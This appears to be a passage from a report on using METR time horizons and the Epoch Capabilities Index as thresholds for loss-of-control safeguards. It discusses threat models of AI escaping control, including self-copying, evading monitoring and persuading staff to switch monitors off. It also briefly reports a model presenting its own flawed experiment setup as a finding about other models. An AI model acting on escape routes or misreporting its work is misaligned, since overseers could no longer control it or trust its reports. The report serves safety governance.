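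The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. "80% success" may refer to the success rate on a task of typical difficulty or to the average over all tasks of that length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which this choice changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

For loss of control, it also matters whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. Nguyen and Fithian find that when METR ran a model on the same task several times, all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao cites a finding that the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is only about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent, with β at 0.84, it would be about seven times shorter. A model that has completed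 a dangerous task once can therefore probably repeat it, whatever its average success rate on tasks of that length.

### The curve

Until 3 March 2026, an error in METR's fitting software made every curve slightly too shallow. The software penalized steep curves, a common statistical precaution called regularization. METR found that this had overstated the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to understate those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, roughly one month of progress at the current pace, and made the trend slightly less steep.

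Even without the error, failing short tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon under the standard curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A developer could therefore bring a model back under a threshold by fixing its careless mistakes on easy tasks, without reducing its ability on long ones.

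METR tried about a dozen curves and compared how well most of them predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Predictions were best when all models' curves had the same steepness and differed only in horizon. The figures below for Opus 4.6 come from METR's analysis, though the approximate ones were calculated from its adjusted results.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
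|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, error corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Allowing for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, allowing for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% figure, so the published 12 hours was probably on the high side. All of them fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last only barely does. Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of method, since it was closest to the end of the suite.

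Nguyen and Fithian question an assumption that most of these curves share. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given model by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, common to all 26 models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one.

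Equal steps on METR's chart can therefore represent unequal gains. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because the time people take on short tasks includes work that depends little on how hard the problem is. METR's own review of 50 recordings, which Witkin quotes, found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

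Nguyen and Fithian tested their two versions on tasks left out of the fit. Both were more accurate than METR's best-performing curve on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where some new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability on a scale not tied to hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of how fast ability on these tasks has risen. It is less certain that ability translates into hours in the same way at every level.

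Their reanalysis stops at 30 hours, and a threshold for loss of control may well lie beyond that. The conversion could flatten again among longer tasks. If tasks of 40 hours and 160 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could take a developer's next model from below 40 hours to above 160. A developer with a threshold of 80 hours would have expected the time horizon to double once more before reaching it. A steep stretch would instead make progress appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the conversion curve beside the horizons, which would let a regulator see whether the threshold lies on a flat part.

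### What a threshold in hours should specify

Anyone who writes a threshold in hours should settle these choices before there is a result. They should also decide which end of the interval counts and what happens when the interval moves. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was 20 hours 25 minutes in December 2025 and about 12 hours six weeks later, after METR enlarged the suite. A 20-hour threshold tied to the upper end would have triggered safeguards in December and stopped requiring them in January. That is acceptable if better data brought the figure down, but the rule should require such data before a developer removes a safeguard.

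It should also specify the version of the suite, the share of tasks with real human timings, and the curve. When the suite changes, the evaluator should run at least one older model on both versions and restate the threshold to match. Another option is to define the threshold relative to a reference model, for example as four times the horizon of GPT-5 on the same tasks. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But these comparisons also change with the suite. Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

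50% is the sensible reliability level, even where the danger calls for a different one, because the time horizon is measured best there. A regulator worried about a model that succeeds one time in ten should keep the 50% level and set a lower number of hours. There is no exact conversion, because the ratio between the 10% and 50% horizons varies by model. By METR's formula, the 10% horizon is about 14 times the 50% horizon for the model with the 161-minute horizon, and about 40 times for Opus 4.6.

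Finally, the rule needs to cover cases where the test is too easy to measure a model's time horizon. It might require the developer to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if it passes more than 80% of the longest tasks, or if the interval for its time horizon extends past the longest task in the suite, until a harder test shows otherwise. This follows the reasoning behind Karnofsky's limit eval, and it will cause some false alarms. Claude Mythos Preview would have activated the safeguards in spring 2026 under the second condition, because its interval extended to 55 hours and the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

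## Checking what one number leaves out

A time horizon becomes more precise once the tasks, success rate and curve are settled, but it can still be a poor guide to a particular danger. Two models with the same time horizon may differ widely in the abilities that loss of control would require. How often they do depends on how uneven real models' abilities are. The best evidence for trusting one number comes from benchmark scores.

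### How closely benchmark scores move together

If a model's score on one test predicted its scores on all the others, a single number would leave out very little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, checked this on 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models tested on both, always at least five, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same subject and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects. So a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too, and staying within one subject improves the prediction only slightly.

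Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses another method, *principal-component analysis*. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the benchmarks measured unrelated things, each sum would account for only a small share. In Epoch AI's data, the first sum accounts for about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average, and a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Epoch AI calls this dimension general capability.

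Only one other dimension stood out from what random data would produce, and only slightly. It has positive weights on tests of AI agents, which include tasks such as operating a computer, doing office work in a simulated company and building factories in the game Factorio. It has negative weights on tests of understanding images and video, and on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI nicknamed the dimension "Claudiness". The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

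Claudiness is small, but it still matters for a trigger based on one number. It is the clearest known departure from general capability, and it separates skill at operating computers from skill at understanding video. Evading control probably takes more of the first skill than the second. Among models with equal headline scores, the Claude models of that period would have been the better agents.

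Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, which all rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training data. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but relying on one number is riskier if the abilities are separate, because a developer could then train one skill far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. If there is a single underlying ability, a model could hardly become dangerous in one respect without its overall score rising. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities.

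Which headline number a developer chooses may matter less than whether it uses only one. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that, until METR's tasks became too easy, the logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A developer that replaced one measure with the other would have learned little new about most models.

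### Where strong models fall behind

Time horizons vary with the kind of work. When METR compared benchmarks from several fields in July 2025, the best models' horizons differed between fields by a factor of more than 100. They were an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, possibly because the models had poor tools. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap persisted, a trigger based on software tasks would fire about two years early for a danger that depended on the weaker skill, and late for one that depended on a skill well ahead of software.

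METR's *June 2026 progress report* finds similarly uneven abilities in agents working inside AI companies. The agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster. They are much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A model trying to escape human control would need all three, which is another reason to think that the software horizon overstates this danger at present. It does not overstate the danger from break-ins, because the agents are good at finding security flaws.

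AI capability is uneven within software too. Cotra points out that by February 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about 12 hours, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the specifications unusually exact, but neither project would have triggered a 100-hour threshold.

METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. If judgment keeps improving more slowly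 than coding, the same horizon will correspond to a different level of judgment each year, and a threshold that suits today's models will gradually become less suitable for newer ones.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and described the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The tasks fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch AI graded them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

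In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led the ECI, met the employee standard. A top index score therefore does not imply that a model can do a professional's whole job. The test is less informative about how much of the job models still cannot do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Models will fall short on a test maintained this way until almost nothing is left to automate.

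Rankings also change with the kind of work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's stronger model for difficult tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 still beats it on two tests in which a judge grades the finished product. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, but they call it bad at software engineering.

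### Right once and right every time

A single score can also hide how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate each model's accuracy on a single try and its probability of getting all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

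The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families on average. The gap grew quickly as models got weaker. The last column below shows what the 16-answer figure would be if a model's errors were randomly distributed.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
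| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models scored much higher than they would have if their errors were random, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped little with it. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low cut its 16-answer score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

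These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the exam got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions.

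GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both lead the ECI, but on the exam's measure of consistency, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 ninth. Refusals and answers cut off by length limits explain about three of the 19 percentage points between them. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of Fable 5.2 is no longer a matter of simple errors, and a user who asks each question once would mostly get that impression. For loss of control, consistency matters most when one mistake would expose the model. A model's trouble counting mugs offers little protection if it can break into computers by typing commands.

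### Why high correlation does not settle the matter

A rank correlation compares the order of models but does not measure the distances between them. Ranking the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* by single-try accuracy and by consistency gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91% on one measure and 63% on the other. A safeguard threshold is set at a level of capability, so a developer needs to know a model's level as well as its rank. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores cannot show that level, because a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

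The wide range of release dates also inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI acknowledges. METR's horizon data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that rises with release date and a part specific to that model and skill. If release date accounts for 73% of the variation in scores on each skill, scores on two skills will have a correlation of 0.73 even if they are unrelated among models of the same age. This is an extreme case, but a trigger has to distinguish between models released within months of each other, and the correlation among those models is probably lower.

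Even if the true correlation is 0.73, some models can be much stronger on one skill than on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, knowing a model's score on one skill reduces the uncertainty about the other by only about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) is 0.68. About one in fourteen of the models that are exactly average on one skill would be in the top sixth on the other, which is too many for a regulator to ignore if it wants to catch a single dangerous model.

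Principal-component analysis is no better at finding such a model, because it looks for patterns that many models share. One model with one extraordinary skill adds little to total variation, so the skill ends up in the remainder that analysts treat as noise. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using each model's five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes unusual models look more ordinary.

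The benchmarks may also leave out relevant abilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider when they assess serious risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to that list, after comparing its labels with experts' labels on a sample of 597. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automating AI research. Five questions concerned autonomy and 31 concerned cyberattacks. Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, related to loss of control. Of those, 813 were classed under misalignment with human intent, and most of these tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

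The study covered a narrow set of tests. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not cover private testing by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Coverage has improved since 2025, and the 11 fields in GDPx include cybersecurity, AI alignment and AI systems that improve themselves, but not evading oversight or self-replication. The correlation of 0.73 therefore describes abilities that people have chosen to benchmark, mostly because they are useful or easy to score. To calculate how closely stealth follows general capability, researchers would need to run a good test of stealth on many models.

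### Testing a number against a particular threat

A developer can check whether a headline number is good enough for a given threat by listing the abilities the threat requires and testing how well the number predicts each one. The *residual* is a model's measured score on an ability minus the score predicted from the headline number. A large positive residual means the model is much stronger in that ability than the headline number predicts.

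Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the overall score is used to predict each subject score, the residuals are +4 and −2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering, a residual of +3. If a regulator worried about a threat that depended on software engineering and set a trigger at 165 overall, the trigger would fire for GPT-6 Astra but not for Fable 5.1, which scored higher in software engineering. The leading models' overall scores are so close that residuals of two or three points are enough to change which model should set off the trigger.

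For a full check, the developer needs a test of each ability and results from a dozen or more recent models. It should leave those tests out of the headline number, since an index will naturally agree with its own ingredients. (Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that feed into it, though the lowest is 0.46.) It should also leave out the model under review when it fits the line

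predicted score = a + b × headline number.

This invented example returns to the threat of a model copying itself to computers outside the company. The headline threshold is 60, and the new model's headline score is 50.

| Ability | Predicted | Measured | Residual | Dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a protected system | 55 | 78 | +23 | 70 |
| Running a long operation without help | 52 | 54 | +2 | 70 |
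| Avoiding notice | 45 | 30 | −15 | 60 |
| Passing identity checks | 48 | no test | unknown | 60 |

The headline trigger has not fired, but the model is already past the dangerous level for breaking into systems, so that ability needs its own test. The model is worse at avoiding notice than its headline score suggests, which may limit the overall threat for now, depending on how the abilities combine. For identity checks, the developer has only a prediction, and it would be a mistake to assume that the model's actual ability matches it.

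The same data show how cautious a single threshold has to be. Suppose that the predicted score for breaking into systems is five points above the headline score, and that residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. A typical model then reaches the dangerous level of 70 when its headline score is 65. If the threshold is 60, a model with a residual of +5 or more is already dangerous when it reaches the threshold, and about 27% of models would have such a residual. Reducing that share to 5% would mean lowering the threshold to about 52. Typical models would then trigger safeguards 13 points before they became dangerous in this way. If a direct test of the ability costs less than those early safeguards, the developer should run the test.

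The fitted line also goes out of date. If a developer starts training heavily on security work, its models' security scores will rise faster than the headline number, so a line fitted to older models will predict too low a security score for the next model. The developer should refit the line with each new generation of models and check the abilities it has trained hardest first.

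## Combining many benchmarks into an index

A developer can avoid tying its trigger to one suite of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a composite index. Whoever builds the index must choose the tests, put their results on one scale, weight them, pick a kind of average, and decide how to handle tests a model never took. Any of these choices can change whether a model crosses a threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks using public code, is a good case for examining them.

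### Comparing models that never took the same test

Averaging raw percentages works only if every model takes every test. If the builder counts a missing result as zero, a model loses points for a test that nobody ran. If the builder averages whatever results exist, a developer can raise its score by running only easy tests. Epoch AI gets around both problems with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

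score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. (For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score that guessing would earn.)

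Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks between them.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

If both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark's difficulty is 0, X is at −1 and Y is at 2. Y is one unit below the new benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3, and Z, one unit above it, is at 4. Z is therefore five units more capable than X, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for Z on the old benchmark and about 2% for X on the new one.

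Epoch AI doesn't know the difficulties or slopes in advance, so its software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores collected for around 200 models. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. The data are still thin compared with human testing, where, as Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, thousands of people may have answered each of several hundred questions.

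The fit determines only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. The scale has no maximum. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130.

### The current scores

A model's ECI score can change even when its own benchmark results have not, because every new result goes into the joint fit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra's score as 169, while the breakdown of the ECI by subject, discussed above, had it at 166. A developer with a threshold of 168 would have had to apply its safeguards under the first figure but not the second. As with a threshold in hours, the rule should name a version of the index or use a reference model.

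In the same month, Epoch AI changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified ranges for each score and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator can use these probabilities as a trigger, requiring safeguards once there is, say, a 20% chance that a model exceeds the reference model, without having to settle which end of an interval counts.

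The new method has a weakness at the top of the scale, where its estimates are sensitive to how perfect scores are handled (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so no finite capability matches a perfect score, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark, while replacing it with 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above. This matters for a trigger because it has to work for the strongest models, which get perfect scores most often.

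### Which tests count, and how much

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These are sensible criteria for tracking general progress, but a safety regulator would replace "economically valuable" with "relevant to the danger". Epoch AI has partly done this with a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

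A benchmark does not always measure what its name suggests. *BenchMIRT*, a method Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to identify which capabilities they measure. Someone building an index for loss of control could use it to keep only the relevant questions from a broad test.

Each benchmark's weight in the ECI follows automatically from its slope and from how close its difficulty is to the model's level. A score near 50% locates a model precisely, because a small change in capability would have changed the score noticeably. In one calculation with Epoch AI's code, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath put a model at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75, while 95% put it at 176, give or take 4. The curve relating score to capability is 5.3 times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty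 in capability.

Missing results can still bias the index, for example if developers publish only their best scores. Epoch AI counters this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards that report both high and low scores. According to Lewis, the index also ignores vision tests when scoring models that cannot process images. This is fair to text-only models in a general ranking, but in a trigger it would be a mistake to leave out an ability because nobody had tested it and then read the total as though it covered everything.

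### Breadth in exchange for hours

The ECI covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite, and it costs little to produce because most of the results already exist. It also stays useful for longer as models improve, because models tested on both an old benchmark and its harder replacement link the old results to the new. The ECI would measure the best models less precisely only if they approached 100% on nearly all its benchmarks.

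Combining benchmarks into an index means losing a unit that people understand. Epoch AI says that a value on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meaningless by itself, and it publishes charts that convert ECI values into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

Index scores can be roughly converted into time horizons in hours. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 19 points above GPT-5, or 3.8 doublings. Starting from METR's two published horizons for GPT-5, 137 and 214 minutes, this gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of between 32 and 50 hours. METR measured about a 40-hour work week, so the relationship seems to have held well through more than a year of rapid progress.

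The conversion from ECI scores to time horizons held up for METR's kind of task, but Naam also compares the calculated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap would remain even if METR had measured the horizons directly, because company research is messier than test tasks. But a regulator who described an ECI threshold to the public as "a week of work" might be off by five doublings for the work the public has in mind.

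METR's November 2026 update includes its own modelled measure, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix separate from their time-horizon diagnostics. Anyone who wants to use an MCI figure in a trigger should settle the same things as for the ECI, above all which tests go into it and what one point represents.

### What each kind of average hides

Suppose an evaluator scores four abilities from 0 to 100. An uneven model scores 90 on three of them and 10 on the fourth, while an even model scores 70 on all four. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product.

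| Way of combining | Uneven model (90, 90, 90, 10) | Even model (70, 70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 70 |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 |
| Maximum | 90 | 70 |

When a danger needs every ability, the even model is more worrying. If each score is the percentage chance of getting through one stage of an operation, and the stages are independent, the uneven model completes all four stages 7% of the time and the even model 24%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this calculation, because it is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The minimum suits a stricter case, in which skill elsewhere cannot make up for the weakest ability. If the uneven model raised its three 90s to 100, its geometric mean would rise to 56 but its minimum would stay at 10.

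If any one of several abilities is enough to create a danger, the index should use the maximum score. For example, if a model could disable its monitoring either by breaking into the system or by persuading an employee to switch it off, a model skilled at hacking would be no safer for being bad at persuasion. The arithmetic mean fits neither kind of danger, but it is right for questions such as how much of a mixed workload a model can handle, which is closer to what customers want to know. Much like a weighted arithmetic mean, the ECI lets strong results on some benchmarks make up for weak results on others.

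The minimum and maximum scores are more sensitive to measurement error than the average. If a model's true scores on four tests are all 70 and each test has a typical error of five points, the lowest measured score will average about 65 and the highest about 75. A threshold of 68 on the minimum would usually miss this model. One badly run test can also lower the minimum, so a rule that uses the minimum should treat an untested or poorly elicited ability as present.

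The same dispute came up over the definition of artificial general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper led by Dan Hendrycks, scored models on ten abilities drawn from psychologists' account of human cognition and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-5 got 57% overall despite scoring zero on storing long-term memories, which would have made a geometric mean zero. Fares Fourati objected that high scores in some abilities should not make up for a failure in others. He proposed averaging the results across a family of means, from the harmonic (which penalises low scores even more than the geometric) to the arithmetic. This cut GPT-5's score to 24%.

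Fourati's measure is better for judging whether a model has the full range of human abilities, but a trigger has a narrower purpose. One of the ten abilities is processing sound, and a threat that does not involve sound should not look smaller because a model processes sound poorly. The developer has to decide which abilities a particular threat requires before any kind of average is meaningful.

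### An index with four abilities

In late summer 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with four abilities for each model and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions outside their field, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly against each other on both kinds of test.

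In the new version, each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the model's abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, passed through the same S-shaped curve. The researchers named each ability afterwards, based on the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively, rather than choosing the abilities in advance.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, around September 2026 |
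|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract and visual puzzles | probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | science exams, advanced mathematics | above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | older, mostly mastered tests | unclear, since the best models have not taken them |

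This version predicted left-out scores much better than one with a single ability. It also gives a separate agentic score, which is more directly relevant to loss of control than knowledge of chemistry is. If the trend at that time continued, models would pass a committee of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027 but would not reach the top human performers on fluid intelligence until mid-2028. A single threshold on the total score would not distinguish between these two milestones.

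The data can barely support four abilities, though. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got a consistent set only by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic scale, low enough that models would soon pass all of them. The capability needed to reach a threshold such as "the level of a skilled generalist" would therefore depend on which run was used.

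The four-ability index also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, which is closer to what escaping human control would take, but the software could not find a stable solution. A scale built from freelance projects and software tasks also does not measure stealth, no matter how many abilities it distinguishes. The agentic score is useful for flagging models that need closer examination, but it is not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for expensive safeguards.

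### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal intervals in this sense. Nobody has shown that an ECI point is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, in the way that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming.

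The size of each step on the index depends on the S-shaped curve. Under this curve, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two, but other curves would divide the range differently. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well; the two versions explain 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the choice of curve hardly changes the overall picture of progress.

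A bigger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose X, Y and Z in the example above came out a year apart. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, progress slowed from three units in the first year to two in the second. If the new benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put Z four units above Y, and progress would have sped up. With a slope of 2, the gap would be one unit, and progress would seem close to stalling. Epoch AI estimates the slopes from the data, but to do so it has to assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

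Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the acceleration that both the ECI and the time horizon show in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models do best. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar change where it moves from single-step tasks to longer ones. If Lewis is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

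One test without such a join, WeirdML, did not show the acceleration. Epoch AI instead suggests this is because models take the test without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Lewis admits that his account is far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become more discriminating and the index could have correctly adjusted for that. His account also does less to explain the even shorter doubling times METR found in 2025 and 2026, when the best models were well past the join.

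Measuring capability by time horizon in hours does not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon about two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, so if capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two releases would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Counting the step as 1.3 doublings seems more reasonable, but Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings are not equal steps in capability either.

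A plain threshold still works when the scale is stretched, because it requires only that models above the line be more capable than models below it, and stretching does not change their order. Averages are more sensitive to the scale. If an evaluator squared each score in the earlier example and divided by 100, the two models' arithmetic means, which had tied at 70, would become 61 for the uneven model and 49 for the even one. The even model would still rank higher by minimum score, and the uneven model would still rank higher by maximum score.

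Safety buffers measured in index points are also fragile, because a developer that acts five points before its threshold may get a wide margin at one level of the index and a narrow one at another. It would do better to calculate the buffer in months, based on how quickly recent models have climbed that part of the scale. This requires a steady trend in the scores, but each point doesn't have to represent the same increase in capability.

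Claims that progress is accelerating depend most on each index point representing the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months in simulated data, where the researchers set the true pace themselves, but with real models they have only the scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index became 1.9 times as fast. If points at the top of that scale take less improvement to gain than points lower down, part of the 1.9-fold increase could come from the scale.

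## Writing a separate threshold for each capability

Instead of an index, most large developers use a checklist of thresholds, so that one dangerous ability is enough to require safeguards.

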